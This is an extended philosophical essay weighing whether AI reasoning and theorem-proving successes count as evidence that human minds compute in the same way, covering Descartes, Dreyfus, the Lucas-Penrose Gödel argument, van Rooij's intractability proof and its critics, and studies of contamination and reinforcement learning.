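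Hindsight is a bigger problem for Agüera y Arcas. In 2015 he led a Google team working on next-word prediction for a phone keyboard. He told the Poggio Lab, a research group at MIT, that he "absolutely did not expect" such prediction to lead to general intelligence, and that he knew nobody who claimed it would. After talking to an early Google language model in 2021, he concluded that the "predictive brain hypothesis", an old idea in neuroscience that brains evolved to predict the future, must be right. But he already knew the hypothesis in 2015, and it had not led him to expect what happened.

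The success could still be evidence for the predictive brain hypothesis. If its probability were only 0.05 on that hypothesis but 0.01 on the rivals, the likelihood ratio would be 5. But he would need to show that the success was less probable on the rivals, and his own surprise is not evidence of that.

Critics of AI also revise their views after the fact. The Poggio Lab's interviewer recalled the historian of science Thomas Kuhn's argument that scientists patch an old theory for as long as they can before giving it up. In *What is Intelligence?*, Agüera y Arcas (2025) describes an "increasingly mad scramble" for new tests that people pass and machines fail.

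The best protection is to name the test beforehand, as Agüera y Arcas did. In the Crockett interview, published in December 2025, he proposed a "golden" test consisting entirely of mathematical statements that nobody had yet proved or refuted. No solution could be in the training data, so a model that scored above zero would have done something both correct and creative. Within six months a model had disproved Erdős's conjecture about unit distances. The result is good evidence for the claim he had attached to the test, that the models are intelligent. Someone could accept that claim and still consistently deny that human thought is computation.

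### Surprise about when and surprise about what

A result can surprise experts without overturning any belief about the mind. Evelina Fedorenko, a neuroscientist at MIT, told MIT News in *The cost of thinking* that until recently she had thought neural networks that could reason were "still going to be a long ways off", and many experts shared this expectation. Her remark, as MIT News quotes it, is about when engineers would build such networks, and a person can get that date wrong whatever they believe thought is.

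A surprising result supports one view over another only if it was more probable on that view. Suppose a computationalist and a follower of Searle had each given machines a 5% chance of reasoning this well by 2026. The result would surprise them both, but the likelihood ratio between their views would be 1, so neither would have a reason to move towards the other. Both should conclude instead that the engineering was easier than they had thought.

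Timing can still matter when a forecast was based on a view of the mind. If someone expected a long delay because they thought reasoning requires a mechanism that networks lack, early success counts against that belief. Agüera y Arcas had held such a belief. He and Manyika write that most of those who worked on early language models thought true AI would require "discovering some special algorithm", even if they already accepted that brains compute. Next-word prediction on a huge scale then did far more than they had thought possible without one. This is evidence about which ingredients a reasoning machine needs, but it cannot be their evidence that the brain is a computer, because they assumed that from the start.

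### People who draw the inference to the human mind

Hinton goes furthest, making the shared-method claim at least for understanding language. The abstract of his 2025 lecture, on the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* page, describes large language models as "by far the best model we have of how people understand language" and as understanding language in much the same way people do. Buntz (2024), in *Why the godfather of AI says skeptics are underestimating AI’s abilities*, quotes him making the same comparison at a conference in Las Vegas. Hinton does not extend the claim to learning. He told Mounk that how closely the brain learns like a language model is "a huge open question".

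Hinton bases his case on more than success. In 1985 he built a tiny language model that learned from its errors in predicting the next word of a sentence. It learned to represent each word as a set of active features, and it used the interactions between features to predict the features of the next word. It stored no sentences but could complete some it had never seen, and it was small enough for Hinton to inspect what it had learned.

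Hinton thinks words work like this in people too. He asks listeners which of two absurd statements seems more natural: that all dogs are female and all cats male, or that all dogs are male and all cats female. He says most men in his culture immediately choose the second, and that logic cannot explain why. The reaction makes sense if "cat" activates features that overlap more with those of "woman" than with those of "man". On WNYC Studios' *How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*, he said that large networks can easily reason by analogy, and that this is the most natural kind of reasoning for people.

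An argument about mechanism can in principle favour the shared-method claim over its rivals, which success alone cannot do. But the example of cats and dogs shows only that overlapping features would explain the reaction, and the brain might store the same stereotype in another way. The example also concerns quick intuition. *I disagree with Geoff Hinton regarding “glorified autocomplete”* (2023), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, objects to Hinton's view of people, not of chatbots. The blogger admits to sometimes answering questions by a shallow kind of autocomplete, but regards logical thinking as something else. Hinton makes a similar distinction when he tells Mounk that human thinking divides into effortless intuition and slow, deliberate reasoning. Proving theorems depends heavily on the second.

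Agüera y Arcas accepts both the sufficiency claim and computationalism, though he treats computationalism as a premise. He infers the predictive brain hypothesis from the success of language models, which he told Crockett are "a very powerful vindication" of it. In his book he goes further and proposes that prediction and intelligence are the same thing. In Marr's terms, this is mainly a claim about the problem that brains and models solve, and they could solve it by different procedures. He and Manyika compare the wings of birds and planes, which serve the same function but work differently. His remark that models use language to solve logic problems "the way we do" comes closer to the shared-method claim, but he also says that they learn very differently from people.

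Another explanation predicts the same success, which weakens his inference. Intelligent people wrote the text, so a system that predicts it well enough has to capture some of their intelligence, even if their brains do not work by prediction. A similar problem affects Centaur, a language model trained on people's responses in psychological experiments. Centaur predicts human behaviour well across many tasks, and some researchers see such models as candidates for a theory of human cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) points out that Centaur may match human behaviour simply because its training optimized for that match. A match that developers aimed for is likely whether or not the model and the mind share the same mechanisms. An unplanned match is better evidence, which is why Fedorenko was struck by a resemblance in her own research that nobody had designed.

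Others draw more cautious conclusions from how closely models fit human behaviour. In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) compared language models with the best existing models of how people learn logical rules. These existing models combine a symbolic language of thought with probabilities, and the language models fitted people's behaviour at least as well. Loo and colleagues conclude that language models may embody a new account of the concepts and computations behind human logic. When two accounts fit the data about equally well, their likelihood ratio is near 1. The result therefore does not show that people reason as language models do, though it removes one reason for preferring the older account.

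Rothschild calls the development of AI an experiment that gives "indirect evidence" about biological minds, and unlike most such arguments, his includes a comparison group. In 2025 he argued that only systems trained extensively on natural language could reason across many domains, while systems trained on images or games could not. His explanation is that language compresses information. Thirty seconds of very low-quality video take up about 2.5 megabytes, nearly as much as all of *War and Peace*, so a system that predicts text has far less irrelevant detail to deal with. This contrast is more to be expected if language helps with thinking than if it only communicates thoughts. But Rothschild claims only that language *can* unlock such abilities. He leaves open how far it does so in people, and concludes that "perhaps" brains use some of the same technology as neural networks.

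Bengio and Conitzer begin with only the sufficiency claim, that a machine's success at a task shows the task needs nothing more complex than the machine's techniques. They then suggest that far more of human speech, and even of the reasoning behind it, may run on autopilot than people tend to think. The sufficiency claim is not enough to support this conclusion about people. A fluent language model does not show that people talk on autopilot, just as Deep Blue did not show that grandmasters win by searching millions of positions. Bengio and Conitzer support their suggestion partly with evidence about people, who often repeat familiar phrases and give stock replies without attending to the question.

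## Arguments that no machine could reason, and how they stand now

The success of reasoning models counts most against the views on which it was least likely. Several thinkers had argued that nothing like it could happen. René Descartes argued from how machines work, Hubert Dreyfus from how people acquire skills, John Lucas and Roger Penrose from a theorem of logic, and Iris van Rooij and colleagues from a proof about the difficulty of learning.

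Rapaport (2022), in *Will AI Succeed?*, holds that only a logical or mathematical argument could prove that some part of cognition is not computable, because computability is a mathematical notion. Mathematicians have proved that other problems are not computable. For example, no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Rapaport finds no argument about cognition that is as generally accepted as these proofs. His standard fits Lucas, Penrose and van Rooij, who offer mathematical arguments. It is too strict for Descartes and Dreyfus, who argued about what machines could do in practice, because such an argument can be good without being a proof.

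### Descartes's language test

In his *Discourse on the Method* of 1637, Descartes gave two ways to tell real people from machines that looked and moved like them. The first was conversation. He could imagine a machine that asks what you want when you touch it in one place and cries out in pain when you touch it in another, but not one that replies sensibly to whatever anyone says to it, as even the dullest person can. The second was the range of things it could do. He thought a machine might do some things better than people but would fail at others, which would show that it acted without understanding.

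Descartes rested both tests on one argument. A machine acts only from the arrangement of its parts and needs a separate arrangement for each action. Conversation and life in general present endlessly varied situations, and no machine could in practice contain enough arrangements to deal with them all. People can, so something other than a mechanism must guide them. Descartes called it reason, a "universal instrument", and placed it in an immaterial soul. He regarded animals, which fail both tests, as machines.

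The argument works against the clockwork he knew and against any machine that only looks up stored replies. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10,000²⁰, or 10⁸⁰, possible strings of twenty words, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Only a tiny fraction of these strings make sense, but even those are far too many to store in a table.

Descartes was wrong that a machine needs a separate arrangement for each action. The small Turing machine that adds 1 to a binary number has two rules, which work for every number. A language model likewise uses the same weights in every conversation, and it computes replies even to sentences nobody has written before. Chatbots now answer sensibly on almost any subject, which Descartes could not conceive of a machine doing. They sometimes answer badly, but his standard was what the dullest people can do, not faultless speech.

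Descartes's second test, which predicted that machines would do some things as well as people or better but fail at others, has held up better. Reasoning models prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove, yet still make mistakes that few people would make. He was wrong only about the cause, if he meant that a machine could not have enough separate arrangements of parts to handle every situation. None of this shows that people lack an immaterial soul, but the argument that they must have one because they can hold a conversation no longer works. Critics such as Searle also reject his assumption that sensible conversation is a sign of thought.

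### Dreyfus on rules, relevance and the body

Dreyfus, an American philosopher, began criticizing artificial intelligence in 1965, when most researchers were trying to program it as a set of rules. *The Metaphysics We Train* (2026) identifies his target as the "psychological assumption", the belief that human intelligence works by applying formal rules to discrete symbols. Dreyfus drew on the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, who held that people understand the world mainly by being involved in it and only secondarily by describing it.

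Dreyfus's case begins with skill. A cyclist keeps her balance without being able to say how, and a chess master sees a good move before working out why it is good. Beginners follow rules but stop using them as they improve. An expert's ability is therefore know-how, trained into the body by practice, and the expert does not use the rules a programmer writes down to describe it.

The other part of the case is about relevance. Suppose a household robot has to bring a guest her cup. A cup's colour is usually irrelevant, so a programmer tells the robot to ignore it. But tonight the guests are telling their cups apart by colour, so the rule needs an exception, and the exception needs a further rule about when it applies. Each new rule raises the same problem. Dreyfus thought people escape this regress because they have bodies, needs and a place in a shared world, so some things already matter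 to them and they don't have to consider the rest.

This was largely right as a forecast about hand-written rules. Programs built that way did poorly, and success came when researchers stopped writing rules and let networks learn from examples. The transformer's attention mechanism, which weighs tokens by relevance, is a direct answer to the regress of rules about context. No programmer wrote a rule that "it" refers to the class and not to the student. *The Metaphysics We Train* is hostile to deep learning but grants that attention can pick out relevant features without that regress.

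A neural network runs on a digital computer and so follows exact rules, but these are rules for multiplying and adding numbers. Dreyfus was attacking rules about things like cups and guests, so a network that works without such rules does not refute his argument.

But he went further. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) summarizes his view as a criticism of both symbolic and connectionist AI for neglecting people's awareness of a world they live in. By 1992 he was arguing that a network would generalize as people do only if it shared their sense of what is similar and appropriate, and that this would take needs, emotions and a body like a human's. This claim has held up much worse. A reasoning model has no body, yet it can pick out the one fact that matters in a long legal question, or the one known result that will help with a proof.

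Dreyfus's defenders can fairly reply that people with bodies wrote the training text and chose what was worth mentioning. The text is full of their judgments of relevance, which a model may have acquired second-hand. If so, a body may have been necessary for such judgments to arise, but not for every system that uses them. This reply applies better to pretraining than to reinforcement learning, in which a model also learns from its own failed attempts which lines of thought are worth following.

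Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, makes a similar case about mathematics, his own field. He writes that cameras and mechanical limbs would not give a machine the hunger, pain, fear and desire that shape human thought. He also argues that mathematical texts record ideas only after someone has put them into words, and leave out how the ideas arose. Einstein told the mathematician Jacques Hadamard that words seemed to play no part in his thinking. This is a good reason to doubt that mathematicians work as language models do, but a poor one to expect the models to fail, because finished texts have been enough for them to find new proofs.

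Recent followers of Heidegger have mostly changed their objection. *The Metaphysics We Train* says that a transformer computes relevance "through dot products rather than caring about it". A dot product multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results, and attention uses it to measure relevance. The objection may be true, but it concerns what a model is rather than what it can do, so nothing a model proves or gets wrong could be evidence for or against it. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* makes a more testable claim, that hallucination, the confident invention of facts, is a structural result of having no grounding in a world. That explanation would be wrong if developers trained hallucination away without giving their models anything like a life in the world.

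### Gödel's theorem and the argument of Lucas and Penrose

A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference so exact that a machine can apply them. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system that includes a moderate amount of arithmetic leaves at least one true arithmetical statement unproved.

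Given a system S, Gödel showed how to construct a statement G about numbers that is true exactly when S contains no proof of G. If S did contain a proof of G, it would also prove that G has a proof, because checking a proof is a mechanical task that S can carry out within arithmetic. S would then prove both G and its negation, which would make it inconsistent. So if S is consistent, it contains no proof of G, and G is true. Gödel's second theorem, which follows from the first, is that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove the arithmetical statement that expresses its own consistency.

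The Oxford philosopher Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, used the theorem to argue that minds are not machines:

1. Every machine is a concrete instance of some formal system S.
2. If S is consistent and includes simple arithmetic, the machine cannot produce the statement G as true.
3. A human mathematician can see that G is true.
4. So this machine is not an adequate model of the mathematician's mind, and the same argument works against any other machine.

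Adding G to the machine's axioms does not help, because the result is a new machine with its own Gödel statement. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* explains that Lucas meant his argument as a method for answering any machine his opponent proposes, by producing a truth that the machine cannot prove.

The usual objection is to step 3. A mathematician can prove only that *if* S is consistent then G is true, and S can prove that too. To assert G itself, she has to know that S is consistent. She does know this for some systems, and *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) restates the argument with the premise that insightful people can intuit the consistency of many formal systems. This premise is too weak, since a machine that works from the stronger axioms of set theory can also prove that ordinary arithmetic is consistent.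 Lucas needs the mathematician to know the consistency of the very system that his opponent says she is, which means knowing that her own reasoning is consistent.

Nobody knows that human reasoning is consistent. If people are consistent formal systems, Gödel's second theorem implies that they cannot prove their consistency by their own reasoning, and they may not be consistent. Putnam put both points to Lucas in conversation before Lucas's paper came out. People can also fail to notice contradictions in principles they accept. In 1902, when the second volume of Gottlob Frege's work on the foundations of arithmetic was at the printer, Bertrand Russell wrote to him that its axioms, which Frege had taken for laws of logic, led to a contradiction.

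Lucas replied that people's contradictions are "mistakes rather than set policies", which people drop when they notice them. He also argued that an inconsistent machine would be ready to assert anything, since everything follows from a contradiction in standard logic, whereas people reject many claims. But a contradiction might lie too deep in someone's beliefs for them to draw conclusions from it, and in some logics a contradiction does not imply everything. Lucas also suggested that people have to assume their own consistency in order to think at all, but even if they do, the assumption could be false.

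Penrose, a physicist, revived the argument in books of 1989 and 1994. Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument* quotes a summary of his later version. Suppose a formal system F captures everything a mathematician can know by reasoning. She knows that her reasoning is sound, meaning that it leads only to truths. So F is sound, and so is F′, which is F plus the assumption that F captures her reasoning. She therefore knows that the Gödel statement of F′ is true. But F′ cannot prove that statement, so F does not capture her reasoning. The objection to Lucas applies even more strongly to this version, because it assumes she knows her reasoning is sound, and soundness is a stronger property than consistency.

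Paul Benacerraf also argued in 1967 that to write down her own Gödel statement, the mathematician would need to know which formal system she is, and that system might be too complicated for anyone to understand. Gödel's theorem therefore shows at most that either no formal system captures human arithmetical ability, or one does and people cannot comprehend it. Lucas replied that colleagues and computers could help her. Reasoning models make Benacerraf's second possibility easier to take seriously, because their developers have a complete list of the weights but nobody can work out from it which mathematical statements a model would accept.

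*Provability of Consistency* (2026) challenges the argument in a different way, contending that the statement Gödel showed to be unprovable is stronger than consistency requires. On this account, it is enough to have a procedure that takes any derivation and proves that the derivation does not end in a contradiction, along with a proof that the procedure always works. Arithmetic can supply both for itself, so machines would have no special inability to prove their own consistency. Logicians can dispute whether this is what consistency means, and G is unprovable either way. Putnam's objection is safer because it does not depend on redefining consistency.

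### What proofs by AI change

The AI proofs of 2026 do not refute Lucas or Penrose. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that the hypothesis follows from Lean's axioms, and Lucas never denied that a machine could prove what its axioms imply. As Klainerman points out, a program that goes through all possible proofs in a fixed system will eventually find a proof of anything provable. The search is usually hopelessly slow, and if there is no proof it may never end. AI makes the search faster, but no procedure can settle every question, as Alonzo Church and Turing showed in 1936. If Lean's system is consistent, its Gödel statement cannot be proved in Lean, however good the models become.

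But a reasoning model can also work outside Lean. It can argue in English, as Lucas did, that a simple formal system is consistent and that the system's Gödel statement is therefore true. The formal system corresponding to the model itself generates everything the model would ever write, including its mistakes. That system is almost certainly inconsistent, and Lucas's argument does not apply to inconsistent machines. Lucas could hardly object that contradictions disqualify the model as a reasoner, since he excused people's contradictions as mere mistakes.

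The proofs do weaken a claim that made the argument more attractive, that mathematicians make discoveries by an insight no computer could have. Penrose concluded that consciousness must arise from quantum processes and that explaining it might take a revolution in physics. If mathematical discovery depends on something of that kind, computers should be bad at finding deep proofs, even ones they can check.

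Machines have turned out to be good at reasoning, and not only by trying every possibility. Physics World reports that mathematicians had failed for 60 years to solve a problem of Erdős's, all starting from his own framing in terms of probability. A language model took a different approach, which led to a correct proof in less than a page. Jared Lichtman, a mathematician at Stanford, compared the proof to those in "The Book", Erdős's name for an imaginary volume in which God keeps the most elegant proofs.

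The length of the Riemann proof misleadingly suggests brute force. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge first said a written version would run to over 250,000 pages, then admitted he was joking. The real figure is about 60,000, and he expects most of those pages to turn out to be unnecessary. He had made the Lean code long on purpose because he found the number funny. His colleagues' later version was less than a hundredth as long.

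Someone who agrees with Penrose can still say that the insight was human, because Alpöge supplied the plan and mathematicians wrote the training text. The point about the plan is fair for the Riemann hypothesis, though less so for Claude's suggestion about the length of the chains, and it does not cover results that models reached with much less guidance. Appealing to the training text weakens Penrose's case, because if a computable process can learn from the products of human insight and then discover new mathematics, discovery does not always require a non-computable step, though it might still require one in people.

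In 1939 Turing described mathematical reasoning as a combination of "intuition and ingenuity". Gödel's theorem had ended the hope of replacing all intuition with formal rules. *On AI and Progress in Mathematics* (2026) goes about as far as the evidence allows. It concludes that systems that learn to prove theorems suggest part of intuition can be learned, and leaves open whether all of it can.

Other criticism concerns understanding. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede want to reserve the word "proof" for something that people can share and follow and that gives them insight, and they think the AI proofs don't give that insight. Klainerman makes a similar point with a nineteenth-century example. Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula of the familiar kind solves equations of the fifth degree, but it was Évariste Galois's later explanation, based on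 the symmetries of an equation's solutions, that transformed algebra. These are good reasons to want better proofs, but not to think that insight is non-computable.

Klainerman also doubts that training could ever lead a machine to new concepts. He asks what "loss function", the measure of error that training reduces, would lead to algebra or the theory of evolution. But one could ask the same about people, who invented algebra with brains that natural selection had shaped for survival and reproduction.

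### The proof that human-like AI is intractable

Gödel's theorem is about what a machine can do with unlimited time. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) instead ask what anyone could build in a realistic amount of time. They assume for the sake of argument that human thought is computation, so a program that behaves like a person must exist, but they claim that nobody could find it in that time by learning from data.

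A problem is tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size n, such as n². When n is 100, n² is 10,000. An intractable problem has no such method, and the number of steps may grow like 2ⁿ, which is about 10³⁰ when n is 100.

The paper imagines an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data on human behaviour and can use any learning method, present or future. Each item of data pairs a situation *s*, written as a string of n binary digits, with something a person might do in it. For each situation, some set Bₛ of the possible behaviours B counts as human-like. The problem, called AI-by-Learning, is to find a program A, no longer than a given limit K, such that

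Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

The fraction |Bₛ|/|B| is the success rate of random guessing. If 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours would be human-like, it is 1%, and the program has to do slightly better. The margin ε(n) can shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. Dr. Ingenia needs only a small chance of finding such a program, provided that this chance doesn't shrink too fast either.

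The proof connects this to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone can sample pairs (x, y) from some source, where x is a string of n binary digits and y is 0 or 1. They are guaranteed that either an efficient program of at most a given size k always predicts y from x, or no program of that size does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to tell which case holds. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is intractable, on standard assumptions, even though the two cases are very different.

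Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. She could give it samples from a Perfect-vs-Chance problem, with each x as a "situation" and each y as a "behaviour", and test the program it returned on fresh samples. She could repeat this many times and keep the best program. If a perfect predictor exists, her method will very probably find a program that clearly beats a coin toss. If none exists, no program short enough could do so. She could therefore tell from her best score which case she was in, and so solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. Since that problem has no fast solution, her method cannot exist.

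Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy". They argue that, however impressive it seems, it will be wrong about human behaviour in exponentially many situations, and that anyone who finds it human-like has not tested it hard enough. They draw the same conclusion about individual capacities such as language, reasoning and problem-solving.

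An AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't directly contradict the theorem, because the theorem concerns behaving as people do and no person had ever produced such a proof. Ordinary conversation is harder to reconcile with it. The theorem sets the standard only slightly above random, and a chatbot's replies are appropriate vastly more often than random strings of the same length. Success at any particular size doesn't contradict the theorem, since it describes how the difficulty grows as situations become more complex. But for the same reason, the theorem alone doesn't show that today's systems, which deal with situations of limited size, are decoys.

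### Guerzhoy's objection

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, traces the argument's failure to a mismatch between its informal description and its proof. The data come from human behaviour in the description, but the proof lets them come from any source that a computer can sample efficiently. The reduction depends on this difference, because it gives Dr. Ingenia's method samples that have nothing to do with people. The proof shows that no fast method can learn from *every* such source, which was already well known. It leaves open whether some method can learn from human behaviour.

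Guerzhoy shows how much this matters by replacing human behaviour in the proof with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Nothing else in the proof would change, so it would also show that learning to label these photographs is intractable, although a neural network learned to do it well in 2012. The proof would even rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones.

He compares the mistake to one about logic puzzles. The general problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula is believed to be intractable, but that doesn't make every formula hard. Formulas whose clauses each contain only two terms are easy. Human behaviour is also highly structured. People's chess moves obey the rules of chess, and their sentences mostly obey a grammar. A learning method whose built-in tendencies suit that structure can succeed where a method designed for every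 source would fail. Children presumably have such tendencies, since they learn to talk and behave like the people around them in a few years.

The proof's defenders could look for a human behaviour that is unlearnable. For example, people can carry out complicated procedures with pen and paper, including some that scramble information beyond recovery. Guerzhoy answers that learning may become easier if the data include the intermediate steps. His answer has become more plausible since reasoning models, which improve by writing out such steps, became common.

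*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) has a different subject but supports his main point. It proves that a system's lowest possible average score, over all mixtures of a set of tasks, is its score on its worst task. A claim that a system is generally intelligent therefore has to specify the mixture, or at least restrict it, and so does a claim that general intelligence is impossible to learn.

Guerzhoy's objection shows that the theorem has not been proved as a result about people. He does not claim to have proved the opposite, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has shown human-like AI to be inevitable. Their proof might be repairable, but that would require an exact mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has.

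Much of van Rooij and colleagues' paper does not depend on their theorem. They keep computationalism as a tool for building theories. A theory of a mental capacity often implies that the mind solves a certain problem, and if that problem is intractable, the theory needs revising. They reject "makeism", the view that cognition can be built in a computer and that building it is enough to explain it. Their theorem was aimed at the first claim. They also argue against the second, and Guest and van Rooij have since restated that argument for Radboud University. People used tables to predict the tides long before anyone knew what caused them, but the tables did not explain the tides. A model that predicted human behaviour perfectly could likewise fail to explain it, whether or not such a model is feasible to build.

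## Why the same answers need not come from the same method

Most people learn to multiply 15 by 23 by working out 5 × 23 = 115 and 10 × 23 = 230 and adding the two. An older method needs no times tables. It halves one number again and again, dropping any remainder, and doubles the other number each time. The answer is the sum of the doubled numbers that stand beside an odd number, shown here in bold:

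| Halve 15 | Double 23 | Halve 16 | Double 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | **23** | 16 | 23 |
| 7 | **46** | 8 | 46 |
| 3 | **92** | 4 | 92 |
| 1 | **184** | 2 | 184 |
| | | 1 | **368** |

The halving method needs three additions for 15 × 23 (23 + 46 + 92 + 184 = 345). For 16 × 23, it needs one more doubling but no additions. The schoolbook method uses nearly the same steps for both problems, with one addition at the end of each.

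A teacher who sees only the correct answers 345 and 368 can't tell which method a pupil used, because both methods are about equally likely to produce them. If the pupil often slips on 15 × 23 but hardly ever on 16 × 23, she is probably halving. Particular wrong answers are even stronger evidence, because each is much more likely under one method than the other. A pupil who halves and forgets to add the 46 will get 299. A pupil who uses the schoolbook method and forgets that the 1 in 15 stands for ten will get 115 + 23 = 138.

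Success at hard problems is weak evidence of a shared method for the same reason. A proof contains more information than the product of two numbers because it sets out steps, but whoever found the proof may not have followed those steps.

### Affirming the consequent

Neuroscientists often compare artificial neural networks with people, for example by checking whether activity inside a network that recognizes pictures correlates with activity in the brain. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, put the reasoning they found in such work into logical form:

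1. If a model matches data on human behaviour or brain activity, it does what humans do.
2. This model matches the data.
3. So this model does what humans do.

The argument is valid, but its first premise implies that a model which does not do what humans do will fail to match the data. Image-recognition networks are a counterexample. They agree well with people on ordinary photographs, yet changing the pixels in a way no person would notice can make a network label a panda as a gibbon.

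Guest and Martin observe that when a model fails to match people, researchers usually keep both the premise and the model, saying that the network needs different training or that the mistake may be human-like after all. They apply the premise only when a model matches people.

Guest and Martin think that nobody, on reflection, believes the first premise. Researchers can defend its converse, that if a model does what humans do, it will match human data. But it is a fallacy, called affirming the consequent, to infer from this and a match that the model does what humans do. It is like arguing that digital clocks show the time, this clock shows the time, and so this clock is digital.

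Guest and Martin also use clocks as an example. Two mantelpiece clocks can look the same and keep the same time although one contains cogs and the other a microchip, which makes them a case of multiple realizability. Someone who studied the digital clock as a model of the clockwork one could learn the time from it, but nothing about cogs.

### How far probability rescues the inference

A match between a model's answers and people's answers is evidence that they use the same method, but not proof. Scientists often support theories by checking their predictions, and such an inference can be reasonable without being logically valid. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that the model and people share a method, and is certain that their answers would match if they did. If a model with a different method would have an 80% chance of matching too, a match raises the probability of a shared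 method only to 24%. If that chance is 10%, the probability rises to 71%.

So the reply removes the charge of fallacy, but matching right answers are usually weak evidence of a shared method, because other methods would very probably have produced them too. Anyone who accepts the reply also has to treat mismatches such as the panda as evidence against a shared method.

Guest and Martin anticipate part of this. They grant that inference to the best explanation has the same logical form as affirming the consequent, but say that it works only when there are good explanations to choose from. They suspect that neuroscience doesn't yet have any. This objection is better than the charge of fallacy because it also applies to people who claim only that a match makes a shared method more likely.

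Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij, in *Modern Alchemy*, trace the mistake to a confusion between copying a substance and copying a computation. Europeans tried for generations to make their own version of Chinese porcelain. An alchemist in Saxony succeeded in 1708, and in 1794 Josiah Spode in England invented bone china, which contains ash from cattle bones. They define a successful copy of a substance as one that has all the relevant properties of the original, so it can be judged by resemblance. That test fails for computers, because machines that behave alike can compute in different ways. They conclude that people who regard the mind as a computer contradict themselves when they treat a machine's resemblance to a brain as proof that the two are the same.

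The contradiction disappears if we treat matching answers only as evidence of a shared method, though sometimes as good evidence. If two pupils both answered 299, a teacher could reasonably suspect that both had used the halving method and left out the same number.

### Learning from what people wrote

But if two pupils both give the wrong answer 299, one may have copied the other. Shared mistakes are good evidence of a shared method only if neither party got them from the other, and language models may have picked up human mistakes from the enormous amount of human writing they learn from.

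In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Many people quickly answer that the ball costs 10p, although the right answer is 5p. A model that answers 10p might have something like the same hasty intuition, or it might have picked up the mistake from the many books and web pages that discuss it. Those texts contain people's working as well as their answers, so even a chain of thought that looks very human may have been learned from them.

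Researchers can reduce the problem by inventing puzzles and testing people and models on them before anyone has published the typical mistakes. But some of the problem remains, because a model may have learned general patterns in how people go wrong.

In 1981 the American philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine whose programmers had listed every sensible conversation that someone could type in an hour. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins with it and prints the next line. When the judge replies, the machine finds one that begins with all three lines, and so on. It could talk sensibly about anything, yet Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster", because the intelligence in its replies would be that of the programmers.

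Language models are not lookup tables of this kind. The 70 billion weights of a mid-sized model fit on a laptop's disk, and a system that small has to compute its replies to new sentences. Block knew that nobody could build his machine, but it only had to be possible in principle to show that behaviour alone does not settle whether a system is intelligent. Facts about a system's size and speed can rule out some methods that are consistent with its behaviour.

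A model can still recall some of its answers if the test's questions and solutions appeared in its training text. Researchers call this contamination. In 2024, researchers at the company Scale AI wrote more than a thousand new school-level problems in the style of a popular test. Some models did clearly worse on the new problems, while the leading ones did about equally well on both. Contamination cannot explain the proofs of 2026, because there were no solutions to copy. Many of the ingredients did exist, such as Stepanov's method in the case of the Riemann hypothesis, but human mathematicians build on published methods too.

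### What reinforcement learning adds

Reinforcement learning could lead a model to methods that people never wrote down, because it rewards right answers however the model reaches them. The standard example is DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which had no worked solutions to imitate during this training. Its chains of thought sometimes mixed languages, which few human solutions do. But R1-Zero began as a model trained on human text, and reinforcement learning may only have made it more reliable at using what it had already learned.

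Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem, before and after reinforcement learning. They counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. If a model has probability *p* of solving a problem on one attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* attempts is

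pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose the original model, or base model, solves problem A on 30% of attempts and problem B on 1%. Training raises its success on A to 90% but lowers its success on B to zero. With one attempt per problem, the trained model averages 45% and the base model 15.5%. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model is almost certain to solve A and has a 92% chance of solving B, while the trained model still can't solve B.

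Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. The base models could solve nearly every problem that the trained models could. They also assigned high probability to the trained models' written solutions, which suggests that the base models could have produced those solutions themselves.

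Lucky guesses explain little of this. Yue and colleagues read the base model's chains of thought for the 25 hardest school-level problems it had solved, and found at least one correct chain for 24 of them. They also found that distillation, in which a small model learns from chains of thought written by a stronger model, did extend a model's range.

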